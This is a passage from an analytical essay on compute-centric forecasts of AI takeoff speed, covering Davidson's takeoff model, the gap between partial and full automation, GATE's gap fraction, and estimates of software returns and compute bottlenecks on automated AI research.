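| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 | 6.1 |

Cutting the requirement by a factor of 100,000 brought the median date of full automation forward by almost ten years and shortened the median takeoff by 1.2 years. The slowest takeoffs changed most, as we would expect if a low requirement shortens takeoff partly by ruling out wide gaps. The table probably understates the effect on them because it includes only runs that reach full automation before 2100, and at least a tenth of runs with the higher requirement don't.

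The effect is weaker when takeoff means going from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI software and hardware research. The median falls only from 4.3 to 3.7 years. The 90th percentile drops from 14.6 to 9.1 years, but the 10th percentile rises slightly, from 1.6 to 1.7 years. On this measure, a lower requirement makes very slow takeoffs less likely but doesn't speed up the fastest ones.

Davidson's personal forecast moved further than his simulation's results. In a post introducing the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he wrote that with a median requirement of 10^31 he would give a 40% chance of takeoff in under a year and 70% in under three years. With his actual median of 10^36, the report gives a little over 20% and 50%. These odds reflect more than the effects of compute, because he also allowed for sudden jumps in ability that the simulation leaves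 out.

*AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's announcement of its joint model, reports that the Full Takeoff Model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated inputs. This shift is as large as the one from lowering the compute requirement, so an early arrival is no longer good evidence that AGI was easy, since it could also come from rapid growth towards a high requirement.

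Davidson also ran individual scenarios in which he changed the requirement and the gap together. With a requirement of 10^33 and a gap of three orders of magnitude, full automation arrives in 2038, compared with 2043 in Cotra's framework. With 10^36 and a gap of four, it arrives in 2044, compared with 2050. With 10^39 and a gap of six, it arrives in 2050, compared with 2062. Raising the requirement a millionfold therefore delays full automation by 19 years in Cotra's framework and 12 in Davidson's. Davidson's dates move less partly because he pairs a higher requirement with a wider gap, which lets AI start helping with research while full automation is still a long way off.

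### Kokotajlo's settings

When Davidson released a draft of the report in early 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested more aggressive inputs. He lowered the requirement to 3 × 10^29 operations, a median he had in mind in 2021 when he wrote a story about the next five years. He also proposed, as optional changes, reducing the gap from four orders of magnitude to two and doubling software returns from 1.25 to 2.5. Software returns are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, and he thought the higher value fitted the evidence better.

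In the Full Takeoff Model with all three changes, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway growth follows in mid-2028, about when Kokotajlo had expected it. Because the inputs came from views he already held, the match shows that his expectations were consistent with the model but doesn't independently confirm them.

We also can't determine from the run how much the low requirement contributed, because higher software returns make arrival earlier and takeoff faster, while a narrower gap on its own would have delayed full automation. But Kokotajlo could hardly have kept the original gap. A requirement of 3 × 10^29 is only about 2.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^27 that Davidson thought too little for 20% automation. A gap of four orders of magnitude would put 20% automation below 10^27, contradicting Davidson's view of how limited AI was at the time.

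### When there are too few chips to run the AI

A very low compute requirement could slow takeoff in one respect, because developers who can train AGI with little computing power may have little to run it on.

In an example from Davidson that Astral Codex Ten quotes, a developer trains AGI in four months with 10^32 operations, then uses a tenth of that computing power to run copies as software researchers. If each copy needs 10^16 operations a second, the developer can run about 100 million of them. Davidson roughly estimates that 20,000 humans work on AI software. If training required 10^28 operations instead, the developer could run only 10,000 copies, half the number of human researchers. With Kokotajlo's figure of 3 × 10^29, it could run about 300,000.

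Davidson warns that if the requirement is below 10^28, a chip shortage might keep AGI from speeding up research much. He is discussing the period between AGI and superintelligence, but a shortage could also delay the end of takeoff as he defines it, because full automation requires enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does cognitive work. In his simulations, chips were rarely the limiting factor. Few of Cotra's scenarios put the requirement that low, since her lifetime anchor has a median of 10^28 and she gives it a probability of only 5%.

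The size of the shortage also depends on why AGI turned out to be easy. In Cotra's formula, if training takes a hundred times less compute because the horizon is shorter, each copy still takes as much compute to run, so the developer can run a hundred times fewer copies. If the same reduction comes from using a smaller network, each copy also takes less compute to run. The number of copies then falls only about eightfold, assuming parameters shrink in proportion to F.

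At the high end of the range, Davidson estimates that by the time anyone could train AGI with 10^36 operations, there would be enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies of it. Developers could use some of that power to let less capable AI think for longer, for example by writing many answers and choosing the best. He thinks this could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and including it brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. A very high training requirement therefore delays full automation less than it would without this option.

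### Replacing the brain with coding ability

The AI Futures Project thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict AGI in the late 2020s. But by 2025 the project believed AI's performance on tests had become better evidence of how much compute AGI would take.

The model estimates the effective compute at which AI becomes an Automated Coder, able to replace a leading project's whole coding staff. The original method plots AI's time horizon against effective compute and extends the trend to the horizon that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. At that level of compute, AI does all of the coding, and the model includes a curve of partial automation leading up to it.

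This is a requirement for automating coding, so it can't simply replace Davidson's 10^36. An Automated Coder may still be worse than the best human researchers at choosing experiments. How long it takes to become a Superhuman AI Researcher depends partly on its research taste, which the compute estimate for coding doesn't measure.

The forecast arrival date of the Automated Coder is very sensitive to the estimate. One input sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, and METR found that changing it could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR considers the model far too sensitive to time horizons.

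Raising the estimate also slows takeoff. In an early version of the model, going from Automated Coder to superintelligence took 2.7 years with that input set to 0.90, meaning each doubling takes 10% less effort than the one before. It took more than four years with the input set to 1.00, meaning every doubling takes the same effort.

The forecast is nearly the same whichever assumption about time horizons raises the estimate of required compute. With the input at 0.99, the Automated Coder arrives in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Leaving that input unchanged and lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months instead puts these milestones in December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff lasts four years and two months in both cases, because both changes raise the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder.

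Takeoff is slower in these runs mainly because computing power in the model is growing more slowly by around 2040. A higher requirement also spreads partial automation over a wider range of effective compute, so each further increase in effective compute improves AI's coding ability less. As in Davidson's model, easier automation leads to a faster takeoff in the AI Futures Model, though in these runs it does so mostly by making takeoff start earlier.

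## The gap between partial and full automation

If full automation needs little compute, it tends to come early and follow a fast takeoff. But when two forecasters agree on how much compute full automation needs, the one who expects a wider gap between partial and full automation should expect a slower takeoff but earlier full automation, because AI becomes useful sooner and has longer to help with research.

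### What the gap measures

Let C₂₀ be the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and C₁₀₀ the amount needed for all of them. The automation gap is the ratio C₁₀₀ / C₂₀. In orders of magnitude, its size is:

G = log₁₀(C₁₀₀ / C₂₀)

Davidson's best guess is G = 4, which is a ratio of 10,000.

The percentages are shares of pay, because *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. It also counts the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber deciding how to fix a leak. About half of the world's $100 trillion annual output goes to workers, so AI that could do 20% of the tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

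Davidson borrows an image from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who pictured AI's abilities as water rising over a landscape. Each patch of land is a task, its area is the task's economic value, and its height is the compute AI needs to do it. The gap is how much further the water must rise to cover the highest peak once it has covered a fifth of the land.

### Evidence for four orders of magnitude

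Nobody can measure the gap directly until AI has crossed it, so Davidson drew on several kinds of indirect evidence and gave each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Suggested gap (orders of magnitude) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in difficulty between fields | More than 3, probably about 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement with compute within one field | More than 4, probably about 5 | 3 |
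| Length of training tasks | More than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size across animal species | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size among humans | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Practical barriers to partial automation | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

Some of the evidence on improvement within one field comes from OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 took about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute to train than GPT-2, and anyone could compare the two. Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need about two more improvements of that size to do the rest, a gap of about five orders of magnitude. He lowered this to four because newer training methods get more out of each increase in compute.

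The board game Go gives a smaller number. An intermediate amateur and the world's best player are about 2,800 points apart on the Elo rating scale, and each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's Go program by 300 to 700 points. The program could therefore cross that gap in four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude. Intermediate amateurs aren't paid to play, however, so if we start from just below professional level instead, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

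Evidence from brain size also suggests a narrow gap. Davidson estimates from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. The gap would be two orders of magnitude of training compute if an AI model ten times larger needs 100 times as much, or one if compute rises only in proportion to size. Davidson calls this "extrapolating heroically", and it does extend the correlation far beyond the people in the studies.

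Estimates of the gap based on comparing species depend on which animal could do 20% of human cognitive tasks. If chimpanzees could, the gap might be one or two orders of magnitude, since their brains are about a third the size of ours. Davidson doesn't think it crazy that rats bred for the purpose could do 20%. Their brains are about a hundredth the size of ours, which would make the gap four to six orders of magnitude. He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

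AI's strengths are much more uneven than these brain comparisons suggest, since they all treat intelligence as a single scale. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. AI does best on tasks where it has plenty of data, answers are easier to check than to find, and mistakes do little harm. It could automate many of these tasks long before it could do the others.

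Davidson estimated how uneven AI's strengths are using Lukas Finnveden's projections of how larger versions of GPT would score on a set of language tests. The models were projected to pass 90% on the easiest test with four or five orders of magnitude less training compute than on the hardest. Davidson reduced this gap to three orders of magnitude to allow for better training methods, then added two because paid work is more varied than language tests. Different kinds of AI could widen the gap further. AlphaStar, which learned to play StarCraft partly by competing against versions of itself, had about as many parameters as the first GPT but took about 10,000 times as much compute to train. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's and others only need a language model, the two gaps might add up to eight orders of magnitude or more.

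The argument from task length is similar. If AI can learn a fifth of all tasks from ten-second examples but needs month-long examples for the rest, the difference in length alone means that training for the rest takes over 100,000 times as much compute. Davidson gave this argument little weight because he wasn't sure that example length was a useful way to estimate compute, or that the two groups of tasks would differ so much.

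Practical barriers narrow the gap by making the first 20% harder to reach, because Davidson counts only tasks that AI could readily take over. In his example, there are 100 small tasks, every job uses 90 of them, and a company can't reorganise a job around AI until AI can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the tasks in random order, it contributes almost nothing to any job until it can do nearly all of them. An AI that looked halfway to full automation on tests might then be close to 0% on Davidson's measure.

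Davidson settled on a gap of four because a gap below two seemed inconsistent with how slowly AI improves as compute grows, while a gap much above five seemed inconsistent with the evidence from brains. His estimate also rises with the compute needed for full automation, from two or three if the requirement is 10^30 operations to five or six if it is 10^38 or more.

The size of the gap makes a large difference to how long takeoff lasts. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give a median gap of three to four orders of magnitude, which AI crosses at about 1.3 orders of magnitude a year. At that speed, takeoff would last about nine months with a gap of one order of magnitude, three years with a gap of four and six years with a gap of eight.

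### Lower bounds and averages

A reviewer of Davidson's draft thought he had probably underestimated the gap. In comments published as *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer argues that progress within one field is the wrong kind of evidence, because the gap depends on the difference between the easiest and hardest paid work. AI had already passed the best humans in some fields when it had hardly started on others. How quickly it went from amateur to champion at Go is weak evidence of how much harder it is to automate a surgeon's decisions than a translator's.

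The reviewer accepts the evidence from brains, but only as a lower bound on the gap. Harder jobs may require more general ability, but AI also has to learn the tasks it is poorly suited to. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two and another shows that it is at least four, then the gap is at least four, and averaging the two bounds to get three would be a mistake.

The reviewer's argument holds for firm bounds, but these are rough guesses, and the largest of several rough guesses is likely to be too high. Practical barriers could also lower the number, though the reviewer has doubts about that argument and would rather directly model delays in using AI than represent them by a narrower gap. On balance, these criticisms make a gap above four more plausible than Davidson's weighting suggests, but they give little reason to choose any particular number.

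### What the AI systems of 2026 can test

Davidson gathered his evidence in 2022 and 2023. Developers have since trained much larger models, which makes some of his guesses testable.

The most useful test is of the compute needed for AI to automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson put this above 10^27 operations with 2020 algorithms, and probably above 10^28. His cruder estimate, based on revenue, was about 3 × 10^28. It assumed that AI could already add $500 billion a year to the economy, which would mean it could do about 1% of cognitive tasks, and that each doubling of that value took ten times as much compute.

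Training runs have probably reached this range. *GATE* puts the largest run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 physical operations. If 2025 algorithms were ten times as efficient as those of 2020, as in Davidson's illustration, that is 5 × 10^26 in his units. Two more years of tenfold annual growth, the rate the slides give for the previous decade, would bring the largest run to about 5 × 10^28 by the end of 2026. So we can now ask whether AI trained at that scale could readily do a fifth of the cognitive work people were paid to do in 2020.

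To measure how much work AI could automate, someone would have to list the tasks in each job, weight them by 2020 wages and judge which ones AI could take over within a year. Davidson thinks this is possible in principle but would involve many arbitrary decisions. AI companies' revenue is easier to measure, but if organisations are slow to adopt AI, revenue understates what it could do.

If the answer is yes and the requirement is 10^36, the gap would have to be more than seven orders of magnitude, which is near the top of Davidson's range. Anyone who finds that too wide would have to lower the requirement. Full automation should come sooner than Davidson expected in either case, but takeoff would be slow if the gap is wide and probably fast if the requirement is low.

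Researchers can also check Finnveden's projections by finding how much compute was used by the models that eventually passed each test. This would measure the spread between tests directly, but it would provide little evidence about the spread between jobs, because researchers avoid tests that are far too easy or far too hard for the AI available at the time.

The argument from task length is partly testable. If AI learns to complete month-long projects after training mostly on much shorter ones, long tasks don't need proportionally more compute. Growth in AI's time horizon is only partial evidence, because it measures the length of the tasks AI can do, not the length of those it trained on. Companies' experience with AI could also show whether they can hand over parts of a job or have to wait until AI can do nearly all of it.

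For now, most new evidence about the gap will be about where it starts. New AI systems can't do much to test the comparisons with rats, chimpanzees and human IQ, and they can't show how much compute the last few tasks require until AI can do them.

### Slower takeoff, earlier arrival

In the toy model, a wider gap brings full automation forward because AI helps with more of the work. *Takeoff speeds report* roughly calculates when this help starts to matter. Davidson expects human effort in software research to grow by about 25% a year once investors take AI seriously. In a simple version of his model, AI's contribution to the growth of research effort is the share of research tasks it can do multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI contributes as much as the growth in human effort once it can do a quarter of the tasks. Allowing for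 tasks that hold up the others raises this share somewhat. With a wide gap, AI reaches that point long before full automation.

Davidson found that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years. He notes that others made the general argument before him.

This works out to 1.5 years of delay for each year cut from takeoff, exactly what the toy model's rate of −(a − 1) gives when automation makes the crossing 2.5 times as fast. That speed-up is Davidson's overall estimate, but the exact match is partly luck, because he estimated it by running several scenarios with and without AI's help, and the results varied widely. In a scenario with a low compute requirement, AI's help cut takeoff in the general economy from 16.5 years to 3.7, a speed-up of about 4.5 times. In an aggressive scenario, it cut the time to automate research and development alone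 from 0.9 years to 0.6, a speed-up of 1.5 times. With these two speed-ups, the toy formula gives a range of 0.5 to 3.5 years of delay for each year cut from takeoff.

Davidson thinks that for AGI to arrive after 2060, the compute requirement probably has to be high and the gap narrow. With a wide gap, AI would be speeding up research and attracting investment by about 2040, and full automation would probably follow within a couple of decades. So in most late scenarios, AI remains of limited use for a long time and then improves quickly.

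It also depends on only the gap changing. Suppose the gap is wide because many tasks are hard to fit around AI. The same difficulty might make AI less helpful to researchers, who would have to keep stopping to do the remaining tasks themselves. In the toy model, widening the gap from two to four shortens the time to full automation from 6.8 years to 5.6 if AI still makes progress 2.5 times as fast. If that speedup fell below about 1.4 times, full automation would take longer than 6.8 years, and a slower takeoff would go with a later arrival. So a forecaster who learns that takeoff will be slow needs to know why before predicting an earlier arrival.

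### An absolute gap or a share of the distance

Davidson's model defines the gap as an absolute number of orders of magnitude. If a user raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 and leaves the gap at four, the requirement for 20% automation rises from 10^32 to 10^35.

*GATE* also has an absolute gap in its automation formula, but users don't enter it directly. They enter it as a fraction of the remaining distance to full automation:

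gap fraction = (log C₁₀₀ − log C₂₀) / (log C₁₀₀ − log C₀)

Here C₀ is the largest training run at the start of the simulation. With this input, the gap automatically widens as the requirement rises, so a user doesn't have to adjust the two separately.

Epoch AI's paper gives the fraction as 0.52 in one place and 0.55 in another, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 0.8. The default requirement is 10^36.5, about 10.8 orders of magnitude above the largest run of 5 × 10^25. Multiplying 10.8 by 0.52 gives a gap of 5.6 orders of magnitude. With the same fraction, the gap would be 3.8 orders of magnitude at the low end of Epoch AI's range for the requirement (10^33) and 8.0 at the high end (10^41).

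To compare the two methods, we start from *GATE*'s default values and make full automation a thousand times harder. The last two rows use the toy model, which assumes progress of one order of magnitude a year before the gap and 2.5 inside it.

| | Starting case | Harder, with gap fixed at 5.6 | Harder, with gap fixed at 52% of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for full automation | 10^36.5 | 10^39.5 | 10^39.5 |
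| Compute at the start of the gap | 10^30.9 | 10^33.9 | 10^32.3 |
| Gap in orders of magnitude | 5.6 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Years until full automation | 7.4 | 10.4 | 9.5 |
| Takeoff duration in years | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

With a fixed gap, the harder target delays full automation by three years and has no effect on takeoff. With a fixed fraction, it lengthens takeoff but delays full automation by only about two years, because AI starts helping earlier relative to the finish. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore makes later arrival correlate with slower takeoff only when the fraction is fixed. Davidson gets a similar effect by drawing correlated random values for the requirement and the gap.

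The fraction can never produce a gap wider than the remaining distance, so modellers don't have to discard runs where the gap is too wide. At a fraction of zero, only AI capable of full automation could automate any more tasks, while at a fraction of one, automation would start increasing immediately.

Its weakness is that it depends on the date. If developers make the largest training run a hundred times larger and someone restarts the model with the same fraction, the gap shrinks from 5.6 to 4.6, even though the relative difficulty of the hardest tasks hasn't changed. The fraction has to rise or fall as developers learn where partial automation begins.

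Epoch AI based its central value on a guess about timing. Some studies suggested that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade, and a decade of growth at recent rates would add about five orders of magnitude to the largest run. Partial automation would then begin at about 10^30.5, with a little over half the distance from the largest run to full automation still remaining. The evidence for *GATE*'s gap is therefore mostly a forecast of when partial automation will start, whereas Davidson tried to estimate how much harder some tasks are than others.

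The two gaps also start at slightly different levels of automation. *GATE* assumes that computers have already automated 10% of tasks, and its gap begins when that share starts to rise. Since each order of magnitude then adds an equal share, going from 20% to 100% takes eight ninths of the gap, or about five orders of magnitude with the default settings, which is one more than Davidson's best guess.

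### Filling in the tasks below 20%

Davidson's model also needs figures for how much compute AI requires to do 1% or 6% of tasks, because investors in the model start spending heavily when AI can do about 6%. These figures can't be derived from the gap between 20% and 100%, so the model assumes that the gap from roughly 1% to 20% is half as large as the gap from 20% to 100%.

Oddly, learning that the hardest tasks are harder to automate can therefore lower the estimated requirement for the easiest ones. Suppose a forecaster learns that they are a thousand times harder than expected, but learns nothing new about the easiest fifth. The requirement for full automation rises from 10^36 to 10^39 and the 20% level stays at 10^32, so the gap widens from four orders of magnitude to seven. The 1% level is half the gap below the 20% level, so it drops from 10^30 to 10^28.5. On a straight line between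 the 1% and 20% levels, the 6% level falls from about 10^30.5 to 10^29.4.

Raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks has lowered it for the easy ones by more than a factor of ten. If effective compute is growing by 0.4 or 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the investment boom arrives two or three years sooner. The rule can bring the boom forward even when 20% automation requires more compute. With Kokotajlo's requirement of 3 × 10^29 and a gap of two orders of magnitude, the 20% level is 3 × 10^27. Raising the requirement to 10^33 and the gap to five orders of magnitude moves the 20% level up to 10^28, but the 6% level still falls by a factor of about four.

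One defence of the rule is that very uneven strengths may make some tasks unusually hard for AI and others unusually easy, so a wide gap above 20% would be evidence of a wide gap below it. That is reasonable when the forecaster is unsure how uneven AI's strengths are in general. The defence doesn't help someone who has learned something specific about the hardest tasks, such as that they need far more expensive training.

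Davidson had a more practical reason for the rule. His best guess was that the distance from 1% to 20% is at least as long as the distance from 20% to 100%. But with a requirement of 10^30 and a gap of four orders of magnitude, even equal distances would put the 1% level at 10^22, well below the largest training run at the time. This would mean that AI could already do much more than 1% of cognitive tasks, and he thought its revenue was far too low for that. Halving the lower distance let him consider wide gaps without this contradiction. He suspected that the exact shape of the curve mattered much less than the size of the gap.

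The shape does affect the trade-off between takeoff and arrival, though. If the requirement stays at 10^36 and the gap narrows from four orders of magnitude to three, the 20% level rises tenfold but the 1% level rises about thirtyfold. This delays the investment boom by more than the change in the gap alone would imply. Davidson found a three-year delay for a takeoff two years shorter. Some of that delay probably comes from this rule, which pushes back both the boom and the point when AI can do a fifth of the work.

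## Returns to software research and the limits on automated research

The automation gap affects how early AI starts to help with research. The effect of that help depends largely on software returns, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If r is high enough, fully automated research keeps speeding up even without more chips.

### The growth law

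Most models of software progress use an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed for technology in general. If S is software efficiency and R is the research effort at a given moment, then:

dS/dt = c × R × S^(1−β)

Here c is a constant and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

g = c × R × S^(−β)

If research effort stays the same, the growth rate of software falls by a factor of 2^β each time software doubles. Integrating the first equation over time shows that S^β is proportional to cumulative research. Doubling cumulative research therefore multiplies S by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings, so r = 1/β.

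Once AI does all the research, effort depends on the software itself. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Writing R = kS, where k is another constant, gives:

g = ck × S^(1−β)

Growth now accelerates if β is below 1, which means r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so it takes two months, and the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If it takes six, they need three months, so progress slows even though there are more researchers.

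The table applies the formula to Davidson's original estimate of r (1.25), Kokotajlo's (2.5) and two lower values. Times are in multiples of the length of the first doubling.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time until S becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 | never |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.0 | never |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.66 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

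The last column sums an endless series of shrinking doubling times, which gives 1/(1 − q) if each doubling takes q times as long as the last. But software can't improve without limit. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the physical limits of a given set of chips, though they see no reason for those limits to lie just above the level of the first AI that can automate research.

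Takeoff can be fast even when r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year, which they think is roughly comparable to AI's recent yearly progress from software and hardware combined. The speed of takeoff also depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. With r at 1.25, ten doublings take about six months if the first takes one month, but over two years if it takes four and a half months.

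### How measured progress enters both forecasts

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing one growth rate by another:

r = growth of software efficiency / growth of research input

This works because, when research input grows steadily, software growth settles at r times the growth rate of that input. A forecast therefore uses the measured pace of software progress both to set how fast AI is approaching the early milestones now and to help set how strong the feedback will be later.

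Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, a continuous growth rate of about 28% a year. With r at 1.25, this implies that research input was growing by about 22% a year. He chose 2.5 years to be cautious, since most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years. If efficiency actually doubled every year while research input grew at the same 22%, r would be about 3.1. Davidson estimates that a less cautious figure would bring full automation forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff. In the toy model, this would raise both the speed before the gap and the feedback inside it.

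Later measurements point to faster progress. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

If research input had actually been growing by 44% a year, r would be half as large, but the measured pace of software progress would be the same. A forecaster who expected both trends to continue would mainly expect a slower takeoff, and would have little reason to change the dates of the early milestones.

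The value of r matters little early on. Suppose human researchers alone double software efficiency every year, with their effort growing fast enough to keep up that pace. Until AI helps, software follows the same path whatever r is. Now suppose AI suddenly doubles the total research effort. The growth rate immediately doubles, whatever r is. After a year, software is ahead of where it would otherwise have been by about eight months if r is 1.25 and about nine months if r is 2.5. The gap between the two cases becomes large only over several years, as the leads approach 15 and 30 months.

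Under full automation, the same two values of r produce very different takeoffs, because each gain in software adds to the research effort that produces the next one. So if a forecaster already knows how fast software is improving and expects that pace to hold, learning r should change their forecast of takeoff duration more than their forecast of when partial automation arrives.

Eth and Davidson suggest a second link. Since r must eventually fall, they think it is more likely to be above 1 if AI automates research soon. This argument depends on how much of the possible software progress researchers have already made by then, which the date only roughly indicates. If automation comes early because companies bought more chips, many software improvements will still be left to find, but if it comes early because researchers found those improvements unusually quickly, r could already have fallen.

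### Estimates of r

Most estimates measure research input by the number of researchers or papers in a field. For computer vision, Eth and Davidson report an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Neither of these two kinds of program relies on the deep learning behind today's leading AI, so the computer vision estimate is more relevant.

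Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the method for vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They also tried a different measure of research input, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 85% a year and spending on compute at 130%. Giving compute two thirds of the weight, they found that research input grew at about 115% a year. Software efficiency grew at about 110%, and dividing this by the growth in research input gives an r of about 0.96.

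| Source of the estimate | Measure of research input | r |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Rough estimate of research spending | 1.25 |
| Eth and Davidson, computer vision | Number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill, three fields of AI | Number of papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Staff and compute | 0.96 |

Of the three fields, language models have the highest estimate and the only 90% range entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). The OpenAI figure is also for language models, but it is below 1 and is sensitive to the measured pace of software progress. If efficiency had grown fivefold a year instead of threefold, the same input data would give an r of 1.4.

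Measuring research input by counting language papers leaves out ideas from computer vision, and measuring it by OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out academic research that the company used. Ho and Whitfill think that academic input grew more slowly, so including it would probably raise r. They also had only an average growth rate for software, so they had to assume steady progress.

Efficiency figures also leave out some improvements. Eth and Davidson think that counting improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools, could raise r by up to a factor of two. They allow up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measurements miss. These adjustments raise their best guess for r to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, which it would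 not be in a software-only takeoff. They put the chance that progress would accelerate on fixed hardware at 30% to 60%.

All these estimates apply after full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that also applies before it. If a 1% improvement in software raises effective research effort by e%, progress can accelerate without more staff or chips when e is greater than β. In the simple growth law, e equals 1 under full automation, but it is smaller while people still do much of the work, which makes the condition harder to meet.

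Cunningham and colleagues apply this test using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reported speed-ups, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents came into use, and they think it is rising. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at the 15% threshold. Two of the researchers describe the calibration as very loose in a note about the paper published by METR (2026), and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

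### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. If AI supplies far more researchers but the number of chips stays the same, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Ho and Whitfill's simplest version treats research effort as a product of labour and compute, with a weight of two thirds on compute. If compute is fixed and labour grows in proportion to S, effort grows only as S^(1/3). Acceleration then requires r to be above 3 instead of 1, and none of the central estimates they report is close to 3.

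Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs. If researchers learn to train a given model with half the computation, they can run twice as many experiments with it on the same chips. Both labour and experiments then grow in proportion to S, and the threshold for r returns to 1.

This reply fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest training run. A company that doubles its software efficiency will normally use the gain to train a more capable model on the same number of chips. An experiment at that scale then needs as many chips as before, so the company can't run any more of them. Ho and Whitfill describe work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu in which labour appeared able to substitute for compute, but only when the analysis ignored the need for experiments at the largest scale. When it accounted for that need, labour and compute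 were each of little use without the other.

Each doubling of software efficiency could instead let researchers run about 1.4 times as many useful experiments with the same compute, which is halfway between no gain and a doubling on a logarithmic scale. If compute's weight is still two thirds, effort grows as S^(2/3) and the threshold for r is 1.5. The central estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.5, so whether progress accelerates could depend on how useful small experiments are.

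OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so researchers can learn some things about large models from small experiments. Automated researchers might also design better experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that some advances help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives big gains in large training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. If much of the software progress of the past decade was like this, it depended on growing computing power, and the historical estimates of r are too high for a period when the number of chips is fixed.

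In some models, extra labour can speed up research only up to a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a maximum speed-up of about 30 times, even with unlimited superintelligent AI researchers, under one plausible assumption about how much research needs both labour and compute. Small changes to that assumption change the limit greatly. In the standard formula with equal weights on labour and compute, the limit is 2^(1/m), where m measures how much each input depends on the other. The maximum speed-up is about 1,000 times when m is 0.1, 32 times when m is 0.2 and four times when m is 0.5.

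Whether a 30-fold speed-up in research leads to a lasting fast takeoff depends on r. Suppose software efficiency had been doubling every four and a half months, and research suddenly became 30 times faster and stayed at that level. If r is 2.5, the next ten doublings take about eight months. If r is 1.25, they take nearly six years, because ideas get harder to find and research effort can't rise any further. That is longer than the 45 months they would take at the original pace, which relied on continually growing research input.

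These calculations show what software could do alone, although in practice companies will keep adding chips during takeoff. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes the same simplification by holding compute constant and letting AI labour grow in proportion to software.

### Parallel work and training time

The growth law above assumes that doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress. The gain may be smaller because two teams can have the same idea and some work has to wait for earlier results. Modellers allow for this by replacing R with R^λ, where λ is usually below 1. Software returns are then r = λ/β, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

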